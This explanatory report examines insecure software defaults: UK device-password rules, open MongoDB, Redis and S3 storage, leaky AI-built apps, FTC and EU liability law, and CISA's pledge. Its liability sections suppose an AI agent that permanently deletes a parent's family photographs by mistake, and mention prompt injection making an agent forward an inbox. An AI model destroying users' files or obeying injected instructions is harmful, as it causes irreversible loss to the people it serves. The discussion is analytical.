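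It is harder to say how much of the rise the law caused, because the series covers manufacturers worldwide, the share was already growing, and manufacturers were also preparing for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. A smaller check on retailers allows a rough comparison between countries by counting how many manufacturers of popular connected products at each retailer have a policy. The 2023 and 2024 figures below come from Neve and Rogers, and the 2025 figures come from Panesar and colleagues.

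| Retailers in | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 23 of 41 (56%) | 55 of 75 (73%) | 70 of 81 (86%) |
| Europe | 38 of 67 (57%) | 43 of 70 (61%) | 58 of 75 (77%) |
| US | 22 of 58 (38%) | 29 of 64 (45%) | 35 of 45 (78%) |

Between 2023 and 2024, the UK share rose by 17 percentage points, compared with 5 in Europe and 7 in the US. The larger UK rise is consistent with the law working, but the US share then rose by 32 points in a single year without a comparable national law, reaching Europe's level.

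Part of that jump probably comes from the method. In 2025 the researchers capped the count at 15 manufacturers per retailer, which cut Walmart's sample from 29 to 15, and the share of its manufacturers with a policy rose from 28% to 73%. If the best-selling brands are the most likely to have a policy, a shorter list will show a higher share. The British figures are less affected, because four of the six British retailers had 15 manufacturers in both years. At those four, the number with a policy rose from 44 of 60 to 54 of 60. There may also be a spillover of the kind Schneier described for California, since a manufacturer that puts a policy on its website to satisfy the UK has one for American customers too.

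Even a perfect version of this series would not measure password security. The researchers chose disclosure policies because anyone can see whether a company has one, and they treat a missing policy as a warning sign about the company's overall security. That is reasonable, but a company can publish a policy and still ship a camera with a shared password. It can also have a policy that doesn't work in practice. In 2025, for example, Tefal's product manuals still gave the address of a disclosure policy that no longer loaded.

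The retailer figures suggest that the remaining problem is with online marketplaces. At Currys, John Lewis and Argos, three large British retailers, every manufacturer in the 2025 sample had a policy, while at Amazon UK only 9 of 15 did. DSIT's research found that 368 of the 416 brands it mapped were on sale through online marketplaces. Marketplaces can carry products whose maker is almost impossible to identify, such as a GPS tracker with no brand name that Copper Horse's researchers found on Walmart's site. A rule that relies on manufacturers' own declarations does little when the manufacturer can't be found. The government is consulting on new duties for online marketplaces, but as part of its wider product safety reforms.

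### Australia, the UK review and business devices

Australia has adopted nearly the same rules. Its Cyber Security (Security Standards for Smart Devices) Rules 2025, in force since 4 March 2026, cover passwords, reports of security flaws and update periods. A December 2025 amendment to the UK rules also lets manufacturers use security labels from Japan and Singapore to show that they comply. This overlap makes it easier for a company to sell the same camera in several countries, but it will also make the effect of the UK law even harder to separate from the effects of other countries' rules.

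The 2023 Regulations require the government to publish a review of them by the end of April 2029, and an interim review is already under way. TechWorks' *UK DDCMS* (2026) announced a discussion on 14 August 2026 between officials and businesses about how the requirements work in practice and where they need improvement. Businesses can describe their costs, but they are a poor source on how many devices still have bad passwords. To measure that, the review would need the results of OPSS's test purchases.

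The government is taking the same approach to business devices, such as office printers and networked cameras, as it took to consumer products. It published 11 voluntary principles for manufacturers in May 2022. Uptake and awareness were still low by 2025, according to *Government call for views on cyber security of enterprise connected devices*, an article from the technology industry's trade body, techUK. The government then proposed a code of practice and further measures to get companies to follow it.

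The UK government published DSIT's *Government response to the call for views on enterprise connected device security* in April 2026. Digital Watch's *UK government reviews regulatory options for enterprise connected devices* reports that 95% of respondents wanted the government to do more and 78% supported new legal obligations on manufacturers. People who answer such consultations tend to care about the subject already, so these percentages overstate general demand. The government plans to develop the code and, as techUK notes, to assess possible regulation, but it has not yet committed to a law.

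## Databases left open to the internet

The British and Californian laws cover connected devices, so neither applies to database software that a company installs on a server. Database vendors changed their insecure defaults without being legally required to. They did so between ten months and twelve years after the first public warnings, and the new defaults mostly left existing databases unchanged.

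A database program listens for connections at one or more network addresses. If it listens only on 127.0.0.1 (localhost), it accepts connections only from programs on the same computer, while 0.0.0.0 lets it accept them on every address the computer has, including any public one. A separate setting controls whether it requires a login. Without a login or a firewall, a stranger who finds the address can read, change or delete all the data.

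*It's the Data, Stupid!*, written in 2015 by the founder of Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, notes that older databases such as MySQL had fairly secure defaults. They accepted only local connections and required some form of authorisation. Several newer "NoSQL" databases, which store records without fixed tables, did neither.

### The MongoDB ransom wave

MongoDB was one of the most popular of these newer databases. KrebsOnSecurity (2017) describes how attackers emptied tens of thousands of MongoDB databases that winter. They searched Shodan for open ones, connected without a login and listed the contents. They then deleted the data, which some may have copied first, and left a single file with a bitcoin address and a payment demand.

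Sophos' *Thousands of MongoDB databases compromised and held to ransom* (2017) reports that one early attacker asked for 0.2 bitcoin, then about $220, and appeared to have received 16 payments, or only about $3,500 in total. But the method needed almost no skill, so others copied it and began replacing each other's ransom notes. A victim could easily pay someone who had never held the data, and hardly anyone who paid got their files back.

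Niall Merrigan, a developer who was helping victims, counted at least 29,000 erased MongoDB databases by 10 January 2017. A researcher at the security company Flashpoint had confirmed at least 20,000. By 12 January the total had passed 32,000, according to *Need help because your MongoDB installation was hit by ransomware* (2017). Shodan listed about 52,000 publicly accessible MongoDB databases on 10 January, so attackers may have wiped more than half of them within weeks. The risk consultancy Kroll (2017) warned on 20 January that Elasticsearch, a database for searching large collections of text and logs, was under the same attack.

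### How long the vendors took

The table gives the main changes and the earliest public warning found for each. Earlier warnings may exist, so the gaps are minimums.

| Product | New default | Date of change | Early public warning | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MongoDB 2.6 | Official Linux packages listen only locally | April 2014 | February 2012 | About 2 years |
| MongoDB 3.6 | All versions listen only locally | Late 2017 | February 2012 | Nearly 6 years |
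| Redis 3.2 | Protected mode refuses outside connections if no password is set | May 2016 | July 2015 | 10 months |
| Elasticsearch 6.8 and 7.1 | Logins and encryption free, but still off | May 2019 | January 2017 | Over 2 years |
| Elasticsearch 8.0 | Logins and encryption on | February 2022 | January 2017 | 5 years |
| Amazon S3 | Public access blocked on all new storage | April 2023 | May 2011 | Nearly 12 years |

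MongoDB's delay is hard to excuse by the effort required. In March 2011, a volunteer packaging MongoDB for Fedora, a version of Linux, added one line to its settings file to make it listen only locally (McCallum 2011, *make mongod bind to localhost by default*). A user, Shtylman, then asked MongoDB itself for the same change, arguing in *mongodb 10gen debian package listens on all interfaces by default* that the default should "lockdown as much as possible" and open up only at the user's request. Shodan dates this report to February 2012.

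MongoDB's release notes show that version 2.6 bound to localhost by default only in the official packages for the main Linux families, and that version 3.6 extended this default to every copy. The company also kept updating its older 2.4 line, and Shodan found that an April 2015 release still listened on every address. MongoDB's *Bind to localhost by default* (2017), the development ticket for the wider change, lists work scheduled for April 2017, three months after the ransom wave. The timing suggests that the attacks prompted the change, although the ticket doesn't mention them. Version 3.6 still did not require a login by default.

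There was a better argument for leaving Redis open. Redis is a database that programs often use for fast temporary storage, and its creator, antirez, wrote in November 2015 that nearly everyone ran it inside a protected network, where extra security would only get in the way. He expected that if Redis accepted only local connections by default, careless users would remove that restriction as soon as another computer couldn't connect. But he also showed that an open copy could let an attacker log in to the computer running it. From another computer, he made Redis save its contents over the file that lists who may log in to his laptop, and then he logged in.

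With his solution, protected mode, the database still listens on every address. If the owner has set neither a password nor a specific address, it answers outside connections with an error message that explains the danger and lists safer ways to connect. The design is thoughtful because a person who hits the restriction learns why it exists when they want to remove it.

Elasticsearch's vendor, Elastic, had a financial reason to leave security off, because it sold logins and encryption as part of a paid Gold subscription. Elastic made these features free in May 2019 but did not turn them on by default until version 8.0, nearly three years later. Version 8.0 creates different passwords and encryption keys for each new installation, which avoids the universal default passwords that Mirai exploited.

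Amazon S3, which customers of Amazon's cloud computing business AWS use to store files in containers called buckets, is a slightly different case. AWS's *Heads-Up* points out that buckets have always been private by default, so an open bucket meant somebody had changed a setting, which a lot of people did. digi.ninja's *Analysing Amazon's Buckets* (2011) tried 2,268 common names and found 131 public buckets and 848 private ones. Many of the public ones held family photos that people probably meant to share, but some held company accounts and personal data. Two years later the security company Rapid7 examined nearly 13,000 buckets and found about 2,000 open, according to CRN's *Amazon S3 Users Exposing Sensitive Data, Study Finds*.

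In 2018 AWS added Block Public Access, a setting that overrides attempts to make a storage bucket public. It was on by default for buckets that customers created through the AWS website, but not for those they created through software (AWS, 2022). In April 2023 AWS extended the default to all new buckets (AWS, 2023). Owners can still make a bucket public, but they have to remove the block before granting access. This makes accidental exposure less likely and adds one step for people who want a public bucket.

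### Whether exposure fell

In *NoSQL Breakdown* (2020), one of the larger studies of open databases, Ferrari and colleagues built a tool that scans ranges of internet addresses for popular NoSQL databases and checks their security without storing their data. Between October 2019 and March 2020, it scanned 67,725,641 addresses at several cloud providers and found 12,276 misconfigured databases, about one for every 5,500 addresses. The team also linked 742 websites to databases that anonymous visitors could write to, so an attacker may have been able to change what those sites displayed.

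A single scan can't show whether a new default worked, but two counts made with Shodan allow a rough comparison for MongoDB. In July 2015, nearly 30,000 copies had no login, and they held 595 terabytes of data. *MongoDB Ransom Isn't Back* (Morag, 2026) reports that by January 2026 there were about 3,100, out of more than 200,000 that Shodan could find. The change to local listening probably caused some of this fall of about 90%. But ransom attacks had also frightened owners and destroyed many of the open databases, so the two counts can't show how much of the fall was due to the new default.

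Redis gives a more direct measurement of a default's effect. Rapid7's *NICER Protocol Deep Dive Internet Exposure of Redis* (2020) found about 103,000 Redis servers on the internet. Roughly 77,000 required a login, 13,590 answered anyone, and 9,255 had no password but refused outside connections because of protected mode, which is on by default. Protected mode was therefore protecting about 40% of the servers that would otherwise have been open.

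Redis's protected mode did not solve the problem. Wiz's *RediShell*, an October 2025 warning from a cloud security company, estimated that 330,000 copies of Redis were exposed and that about 60,000 of them had no password. That share was 18%, compared with 22% in Rapid7's count, though some of the 60,000 may have been in protected mode. The share may have fallen a little, but the number of exposed copies had tripled.

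For cloud storage, the best evidence comes from Datadog, a company that monitors its customers' cloud systems. Its *State of Cloud Security* for 2023 reports that Block Public Access covered 52% of S3 buckets in October 2022, before AWS changed the default, and 72% in 2023. The 2024 edition reports 79% coverage in September 2024. But the share of buckets that were public barely changed, from 1.5% in 2023 to 1.48% in 2024.

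A bucket with the block on cannot be public, so every public bucket was unblocked. Public buckets made up about 5% of unblocked buckets in 2023 and 7% in 2024. The block seems to have spread mostly to buckets that weren't public anyway. Some public buckets are public on purpose. There is no figure for public buckets from before April 2023, so an earlier fall could have gone unrecorded.

Microsoft's rival service, Azure, looks like a clearer success. In November 2023, Microsoft began blocking public access to new storage accounts by default. The share of storage containers that were public fell from 5% just before the change to 2.6% a year later. Datadog credits secure defaults for the fall, which seems plausible, but its 2024 sample drew on customers of more Datadog products than its 2023 sample, so a different mix of companies could explain part of the fall.

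### Why old databases stay open

A new default usually applies only to new installations. AWS said that nothing would change for existing buckets, and Elastic's automatic setup skips clusters upgraded from older versions. Vendors have a decent reason for this, since an update that required a login would break every program that used the database without one. But it means that the databases most likely to be open keep their old settings.

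Datadog's figures for rented servers show how slowly a safer default spreads. AWS has a protection that makes a server's access credentials harder to steal, and has gradually made it the default for more kinds of new server. In 2024, 42% of servers launched in the previous two weeks enforced it, compared with 10% of those more than a year old. Replacing old servers would spread the protection, but owners have little reason to replace a database that works.

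Many people also install old software without realising it. In Shodan's 2015 scan, 40% of the open MongoDB copies ran version 1.8.1, which was already very old. Most were at cloud hosting companies, and Shodan's founder suspected that the ready-made system images customers start from were out of date. Rapid7's *The Ransomware Chronicles A DevOps Survival Guide* (2017) found that most of the hosts it looked at didn't offer secure-by-default images for these databases. RedHunt Labs' *Thousands of Unauthenticated Databases Exposed on the Internet* counted 20,098 exposed copies of Elasticsearch, and the second most common version was also long outdated, at 1.4.1.

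Users sometimes get a database whose protection someone else has already turned off. By 2018 antirez had learned of popular system images whose installation scripts switched protected mode off. He called the experience a lesson about "safe defaults that can be trivially disabled by users". Morag found 763 packages on Docker Hub, a site for sharing software, that set MongoDB to listen on every address. Most had few downloads, but two projects had more than 15,000 each. Such a package exposes the database only if the user also opens a route to it from outside, which people often do to reach it from another computer.

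A weakness of local listening as a default is that it blocks a common legitimate use, connecting from another machine. People therefore look for the setting that turns it off, and the quickest fix they find may open the database to the whole internet. A login lets the owner connect from elsewhere while keeping strangers out. Elasticsearch's change was better in this respect than MongoDB's, although it came much later.

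An open database works normally, so its owner may not find out it is open until someone attacks it. *Stratosphere* (2023), a study of public storage buckets, put decoy buckets online and saw unsolicited traffic within 24 hours. Amazon seemed to take months to warn owners about vulnerable settings, and in one case years.

### Who paid

Attackers are still making money from open databases, though not much. *The Hidden Ransomware Economy Running on Exposed Databases* (Paganini, 2026) describes a five-year study by the Ransomnews Research Team. The team found ransom or deletion notes on 30,515 of 65,907 exposed systems, which had held more than 215 billion records. It traced 512 bitcoin wallets named in the notes, and 318 had never received a payment. The others had received 9.78 bitcoin in total, worth about $753,000.

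That total casts doubt on Morag's estimate of ransom payments. Morag found ransom notes on 1,416 of 3,100 open MongoDB databases and suggests that owners of some of the others may have paid up to $842,000 in total. That is more than Ransomnews traced across several kinds of database in five years. It seems more likely that attackers had not yet reached many of the databases without notes, or that these were decoys or empty test systems. Attackers had hit 46% of exposed MongoDB databases in Morag's snapshot and almost 100% in the Ransomnews data. Some of that gap may arise because the snapshot is being compared with five years of data.

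Most of the harm therefore falls on the owners who lose data and the people it describes. Privacy regulators have added penalties for owners. In December 2020 the US Federal Trade Commission settled with SkyMed, a seller of emergency travel plans, after a researcher found about 130,000 of its membership records in an open cloud database. The company had to set up a security programme with regular outside assessments but paid no fine. In December 2021 France's privacy regulator, CNIL, fined the payment company SlimPay €180,000, or about 1.5 cents for each of the roughly 12 million people whose data it had left on a server open to the internet after a research project ended.

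Both penalties fell on the company that held the data, and neither order imposed anything on a database vendor. This is reasonable up to a point, since SlimPay chose to put the data there and forgot about it. Extortionists also treat the company holding the data as responsible, and some of the notes in the Ransomnews study threaten to report the victim to European regulators.

People often choose a database long before they think about fines, so fining customers gives vendors less reason to improve than it would if customers chose safer databases to avoid fines. Elastic's *Getting started with security enabled by default in three easy steps* (2021) describes a familiar pattern in which somebody builds a trial system with sample data and no security, the project succeeds, and the trial becomes the live system. At the start, people choose the database that is easiest to install, so the vendor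 gains a user by leaving security off. If the customer is fined years later, the vendor loses nothing unless the publicity hurts its reputation.

### AI-built apps with the same fault

Since 2025 the same mistake has turned up in apps that people build by describing them to an AI model. Lovable, a popular service of this kind, often stores an app's data with Supabase, a company that hosts databases. A web page can query a Supabase database directly, using a key that any visitor can find in the page's code. This is safe if the database has row-level security, meaning rules about which records each visitor may read or change. With row-level security off, the public key can give any visitor access to whole tables.

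Matt Palmer, who worked for Lovable's competitor Replit, reported in May 2025 that 170 of the 1,645 Lovable apps he and a colleague had scanned, about 10%, gave outsiders access to data they should not have had. The sample came from Lovable's own showcase. Palmer had an interest in making Lovable look bad, but anyone could test for the fault by sending the same queries without logging in.

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents whose founder said he had not written any of its code. In early 2026, Wiz's researchers found that its Supabase database had no working access rules. They could read about 1.5 million login tokens for agents and 35,000 email addresses, and could also change posts. Moltbook fixed the problem within hours of hearing from Wiz.

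At the time of the Lovable findings, Supabase turned on row-level security automatically for tables made in its visual editor, but not for those made with database commands, which is how an AI model normally makes them. The safer default therefore did not protect the apps whose owners were least likely to know that the setting existed.

Lovable responded by adding a security scan before publication. Palmer objected that the scan checked whether access rules existed, not whether they worked, so an app could pass with a rule that let everyone in. Lovable also disputed the flaw's entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own app's data. Database vendors could say much the same about their customers in 2017, but those customers had installed the database themselves, while many of Lovable's had only described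 the app they wanted.

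## Suing over insecure defaults

Vendors sued in American courts have long argued, as Lovable does, that customers are responsible for protecting their own data. Private customers have rarely beaten that argument. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has had more success, settling with three makers of cameras and routers. From 9 December 2026, a new EU law should give consumers a much stronger claim of their own, but only for some of the losses an insecure default can cause.

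### Three cases against device makers

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads customers about something important, for example by calling an insecure camera secure. A practice can be unfair without a false statement, but the FTC must show that it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and that its benefits do not outweigh that injury. If a vendor promises nothing about security, the FTC can usually sue it only for unfairness.

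TRENDnet sold SecurView cameras for monitoring homes and businesses. According to HotHardware's *FTC Issues Warning of Insecure TRENDnet Home Surveillance IP Cameras*, the FTC alleged that from at least April 2010 the company failed to design and test its software properly, including the setting for the cameras' password requirement. Anyone with a camera's internet address could watch its feed without logging in. A hacker published the flaw in January 2012, and other people soon posted links to the live feeds of nearly 700 cameras. Some feeds showed babies asleep in their cribs and children playing, the security news site SC Media reported. The case was the FTC's first over an everyday internet-connected product, according to the law firm Hunton.

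The defaults in the ASUS case were more obviously bad. The FTC alleged that ASUS set both the username and password on every router to "admin" and let owners keep them. Owners could plug a USB drive into the router and reach their files from elsewhere through a service called AiDisk. By default, AiDisk opened the drive to anyone on the internet, according to the technology news site eWeek. Strangers could skip the login page of a similar service, AiCloud, by typing a particular web address. In 2014 hackers used these flaws to get into more than 12,900 drives. ASUS had advertised the services as safe and private.

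The FTC sued D-Link in January 2017 over security flaws in its routers and cameras. It alleged, among other things, that D-Link's camera software had a built-in login with "guest" as both username and password. Unlike in the other two cases, the FTC did not identify anyone harmed by an attacker.

| Company | Legal theory | Outcome | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRENDnet | Unfairness and deception | Settled in 2013, final order in 2014 | Every two years for 20 years |
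| ASUS | Unfairness and deception | Settled in 2016 | For 20 years |
| D-Link | One unfairness count and five deception counts | Court dismissed three counts in 2017, settled in 2019 | Every two years for 10 years |

None of the three companies paid a fine. An FTC notice from this period explained that a final order has the force of law for future conduct, and that each later violation can bring a penalty of up to $16,000. In the earlier camera example, the vendor would keep the £100,000 it had saved and pay for audits and repairs. The FTC (2014) also made TRENDnet tell customers about the flaw and give them two years of free technical support, which at least helped people who already owned a camera.

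The FTC's orders improved over time. Under the D-Link order, the auditor must cite specific evidence and cannot rely only on what D-Link's managers say, and the FTC must approve the auditor. Still, no one seems to have published measurements of how the three companies' defaults changed after they settled.

### Why the unfairness claim against D-Link failed

Judge James Donato dismissed the unfairness claim in September 2017 because the FTC had not alleged any substantial injury. He wrote that the FTC "does not identify a single incident" in which someone had accessed or misused a consumer's sensitive information (quoted in *Judge dismisses ‘unfairness’ allegations citing complete lack of consumer harm* by the Cause of Action Institute, which represented D-Link). The FTC had described what attackers could do, but Donato wanted facts showing that they had done it or were likely to.

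Donato also dismissed two of the deception counts because the FTC had not identified the misleading statements precisely enough, according to WilmerHale's *District Court Dismisses FTC's "Unfairness" Claim Against Internet of Things Manufacturer*. He let the other three proceed. He suggested that the unfairness claim might have been stronger if the FTC had tied it to D-Link's promises, since people who pay for a secure device and get an insecure one have lost something. That argument would not help the FTC against a vendor that makes no promises about security.

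This was one trial judge's ruling on a thinly argued claim, and he allowed the FTC to try again. The case then settled without any finding of liability. The ruling still exposes a weakness in using unfairness against insecure defaults, because it is hard to find victims before strangers get in. The FTC could have pointed to the 700 TRENDnet cameras and the 12,900 ASUS drives, but strangers had already got into those.

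### How precise an order has to be

The FTC's case against LabMD, a medical testing company, shows what can go wrong even when the agency can point to an actual leak. In 2005 LabMD's billing manager installed a file-sharing program that exposed the personal information of 9,300 people, including medical details and Social Security numbers, according to the National Law Review. The FTC later ordered LabMD to run a reasonable data security programme, with a risk assessment, safeguards against the risks it found, and oversight of suppliers.

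LabMD challenged the order, and in June 2018 a federal appeals court threw it out because it was too vague. The court assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's poor security was unfair, so the FTC kept its power to bring such cases. Justia's *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018) explains that the order did not tell LabMD to stop any specific act. Bloomberg Law's *In Bellwether Data Security Case, 11th Cir. Rejects FTC Order* (2018) quotes the court as saying that the order demanded a complete overhaul and "says precious little about how this is to be accomplished".

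Suppose LabMD had set up a security programme, and the FTC then complained that the company still allowed file-sharing programs on some computers. Each side would bring an expert to say whether a reasonable security programme needs to block them, and the judge would find no answer in the order. Yet LabMD could face penalties for breaking that order. An order to block file-sharing programs on every staff computer would have avoided the problem, because the judge could check whether LabMD had done so.

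A law can still use the word "reasonable", as California's SB-327 does, because a manufacturer accused of breaking it can argue in court about what the word requires before facing any penalty. LabMD's order came at the end of the process, and breaking it would have led straight to penalties. A general duty can therefore be the basis for a case, but the order that follows should name particular acts. The D-Link settlement, a year after LabMD, partly did this by listing steps such as testing products before release and providing automatic updates.

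An order to ship an AI agent with "reasonable permissions" would repeat the mistake. An order could instead require the vendor to keep file deletion off until the user has chosen a folder and turned deletion on. That would be much easier to enforce, since an inspector could test it on a new installation. But the vendor could comply and still let the agent overwrite files or send email without asking.

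### Why buyers rarely win

A customer can sue without waiting for the FTC, but American law makes private claims hard to win. Most states apply some form of the economic loss rule, under which a person suing over negligence or a defective product can generally recover for injury or damage to other property, but not for purely financial loss. If an attacker uses a router's default password to send its owner to a fake banking site, the router still works and nobody is hurt. A court may well treat the stolen money as purely financial loss and leave the owner to sue under the contract.

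The contract usually favours the vendor. Vendors often license software "as is" and cap what they must pay if it fails. In *M.A. Mortenson v. Timberline Software* (2000), a construction company used faulty software to prepare a bid that came out about $1.95 million too low. Washington State's Supreme Court upheld the licence, which limited the company's claim to the price of the software.

People who never bought the product have not agreed to a licence, but the economic loss rule often applies to them as well. The owner of a website that Mirai knocked offline lost sales and staff time. The owner would also have to prove which manufacturers' devices took part, and that attackers got in through a default password rather than another flaw. If 200,000 devices did £1 million of damage, each device's share would be £5. A manufacturer of 2,000 of them would owe £10,000, which might not cover the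 cost of expert evidence.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

Some of this should soon be easier for consumers in Europe. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985 and covers products that reach the EU market from 9 December 2026. The injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless.

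Software, including AI systems, counts as a product whether it runs on a laptop or in the cloud. The developer counts as the manufacturer, as does a company that sells somebody else's agent under its own brand. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also claim against the importer. If nobody further up the supply chain can be found in the EU, a retailer becomes liable unless it names its supplier or another responsible company within a month of being asked. This would help with products like the Kimwolf television boxes, whose makers are hard to trace.

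Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers produce and supply it outside any commercial activity. The exemption ends if they charge for it, or take personal data in exchange and use it for more than improving the software's security or compatibility. If a company builds exempt software into a commercial product, an injured person can sue the company but not the software's developers. Someone who downloads a free copy of an agent such as OpenClaw may therefore have nobody to sue, while someone who buys a hosted version could sue the company that sold it.

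Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public can rightly expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use and cybersecurity requirements relevant to safety. According to the recitals, which explain how to read the directive, foreseeable use can include mistakes people make when they aren't concentrating, and a warning cannot make a defective product safe. The rule on warnings matters for defaults because vendors have often answered complaints about them by pointing to the manual.

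The court must presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is a likely source of such requirements. The court must also presume a defect if the damage came from an obvious malfunction, or if the manufacturer fails to hand over relevant evidence it must disclose. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and so doesn't have to explain how an AI model works internally. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

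Businesses worry about how courts will use the presumptions. The law firm Faegre Drinker reports that the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the European Commission for guidance. The forum fears that differences between countries will increase the risk of litigation. This concern has some basis, since Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) finds that the Finnish and Swedish proposals appear to set a lower bar for "excessive difficulties" than the directive does.

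The directive is much more restrictive about which losses it covers. Individuals can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use for work at all. They no longer have to bear the first €500 of property damage themselves (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). But purely financial losses and breaches of privacy do not qualify on their own, and companies cannot claim for their losses. So the owner of a website that a botnet knocked offline could not claim under the directive. If a prompt injection made an agent forward someone's inbox to a stranger, the victim would have to claim under data protection law instead.

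Money that an agent spends or loses by mistake also falls outside the directive. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes clients bear losses from its AI agent. The directive bans contract terms that limit liability for the damage it covers, but it doesn't stop a bank from limiting its liability for lost money. The European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive. EU lawmakers are split over bringing such rules back, according to Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026).

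### Which countries have passed it

Each EU country has to put the directive into its own law by 9 December, and many are late. In August, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), 12 with draft laws and seven that had taken only initial steps. It found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that Germany's parliament passed its law in October. That makes at least four of the 27, and others may have finished during the autumn. Januschewsky reports that Austria had not put a government bill before parliament by 4 December.

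The delay matters because the directive does not apply directly, as the law firm Covington (2025) explains. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person suing a company would normally have to rely on existing national law.

### An agent that deletes family photographs

Suppose a parent in Munich buys an AI agent in March 2027 and asks it to tidy a folder of family photographs. The vendor shipped the agent with permission to delete files without asking. The agent mistakes thousands of the photographs for duplicates and permanently deletes them, and the parent has no backup.

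Several parts of the claim are well established. The agent is a product, its commercial developer is the manufacturer, and the photographs are private data whose destruction counts as damage. An "as is" licence makes no difference. If an attacker had caused the deletion by prompt injection, this would not reduce the vendor's liability for a defective agent.

If the vendor first released the agent in October 2026, the old rules may still apply, unless a later update changed the agent so much that it counts as a new product. Vendors update agents constantly, and courts will have to decide which updates create a new product.

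The parent should be able to prove that the agent deleted the files if there is a log of its actions. Once the claim is plausible, the court can order the vendor to disclose any log the vendor holds. If the only log was on the parent's computer and is gone, it may be hard to rule out that another family member deleted the files by mistake.

The hardest question is whether the permission to delete made the agent defective. The parent can argue that people expect software not to destroy irreplaceable files without asking, and that misidentifying duplicates is a foreseeable error. The vendor can reply that tidying a folder often means deleting things, and that every computer's file manager can delete files too. Pointing to a rival agent that asks first would not be enough to prove a defect. If the parent had asked only for the photographs to be sorted by date, deleting them would look much more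 like an obvious malfunction.

A specific rule on agents' permissions would make this step far easier. If the law required vendors to ship agents with deletion turned off, the parent could show that this agent broke the rule, and the court would presume a defect. Without such a rule, the parent has to convince a judge of what the public expects from a product that most people have only just started using.

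The vendor could also blame the parent. A court may reduce compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, and the vendor would probably point to the missing backup. The vendor would have a better argument if the agent had shown an approval prompt and the parent had clicked "yes" without reading it, although the parent could reply that the directive treats inattention as foreseeable.

Even a parent who wins may not get much. The directive covers material losses, such as the cost of recovering the files, and leaves compensation for sentimental loss to national law. Covington notes that Germany's draft follows general civil-law principles on sentimental loss, and German law mostly reserves such compensation for harm to the person. If a specialist could restore the photographs for €500, the parent would have a clear claim for €500. If nobody could restore them, the loss would be worse,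 but the photographs' market value might be close to zero. If the parent could restore them from a free backup, there would be no material loss.

Small claims put little pressure on a vendor. If 1,000 users each had a €500 claim but only one in 20 sued, the vendor would pay €25,000 plus legal costs, rather than the €500,000 it owed. The directive allows representative actions, in which a consumer organisation sues on behalf of many people, and these could bring the total much closer to the full amount.

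## The US Secure by Design pledge

In May 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA tried to change vendors' defaults without a law or a lawsuit, by asking software companies to sign a public pledge to improve their security within a year. There was no penalty for falling short. Hundreds signed, and several large companies tightened their defaults soon afterwards. But the best-documented change followed a wave of break-ins, and CISA counted only a small minority of signatories that had published results.

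### What the companies promised

The pledge began with 68 companies, which CISA described as leading software manufacturers. It has seven goals. Companies promise to work towards:

- wider use of multi-factor authentication (MFA), which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password
- fewer default passwords
- fewer flaws of at least one common type
- quicker installation of security updates by customers
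- a vulnerability disclosure policy
- fuller public records of flaws
- better evidence for customers when somebody breaks in

CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* covers business software, including cloud services, but not the consumer devices that the UK and California regulate. Each company promises only a "good-faith effort" to work towards the pledge's goals over the year after it signs. If it makes no measurable progress on a goal, it is encouraged, but not required, to tell CISA what went wrong.

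The default-password goal is broader than the password laws in that it aims to reduce the share of exploitable default passwords in use, including in products that customers already own. CISA suggests giving each installation its own random password, requiring whoever installs the product to create a strong one, or using a setup password that expires. It also suggests updates or campaigns to move existing customers off shared passwords.

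Each company decides how to show progress. It could publish the number of its products that still have default passwords or the number of customers it has moved off them, but a blog post about how it is phasing them out would also count. It can start with only some of its products. Suppose a company sells one product to 500 customers and another to 50,000, both with a shared factory password. If it fixes only the first and writes a post about it, it has made measurable progress under the pledge, even though about 99% of its customers still have the shared password.

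The original version of the pledge had firmer commitments, but industry executives resisted it, according to the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive. Jack Cable, a CISA adviser who helped lead the programme, said in The Record's *CISA’s Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress* that it could succeed only if companies felt comfortable committing to it. That is probably true of a voluntary scheme, but it means a long list of signatories is weak evidence that the pledge is demanding.

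### How many companies reported

Nobody seems to have published a full count of the signatories that reported. In late October 2024, when 248 companies had signed, Cable put the number of reports showing concrete, measurable progress at "maybe 15 or so". That is about 6% of signatories if each report came from a different company. No signatory had yet reached its one-year deadline, so the low figure didn't mean that the others had failed.

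In the same interview, Cable said that the results had "exceeded expectations". In context, he was judging the companies that had already reported, whose level of detail had pleasantly surprised him. Bugcrowd, a security company that had itself signed the pledge, complained that many signatories had shown no tangible progress after six months, and called this an "accountability gap". The two views are compatible. Bugcrowd sells vulnerability disclosure programmes, so it gains if more companies take the pledge seriously, but Cable's own numbers support its complaint.

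The first 68 companies reached their deadline in May 2025. A version of CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* from the following month lists only ten companies, which is at most 15% of the original group. The list is incomplete, because Bugcrowd credits Tenable and Trend Micro with detailed public reports and neither appears on it. Cable had expected the page to expose companies that published nothing, but it can't do that reliably if it also leaves out companies that did publish.

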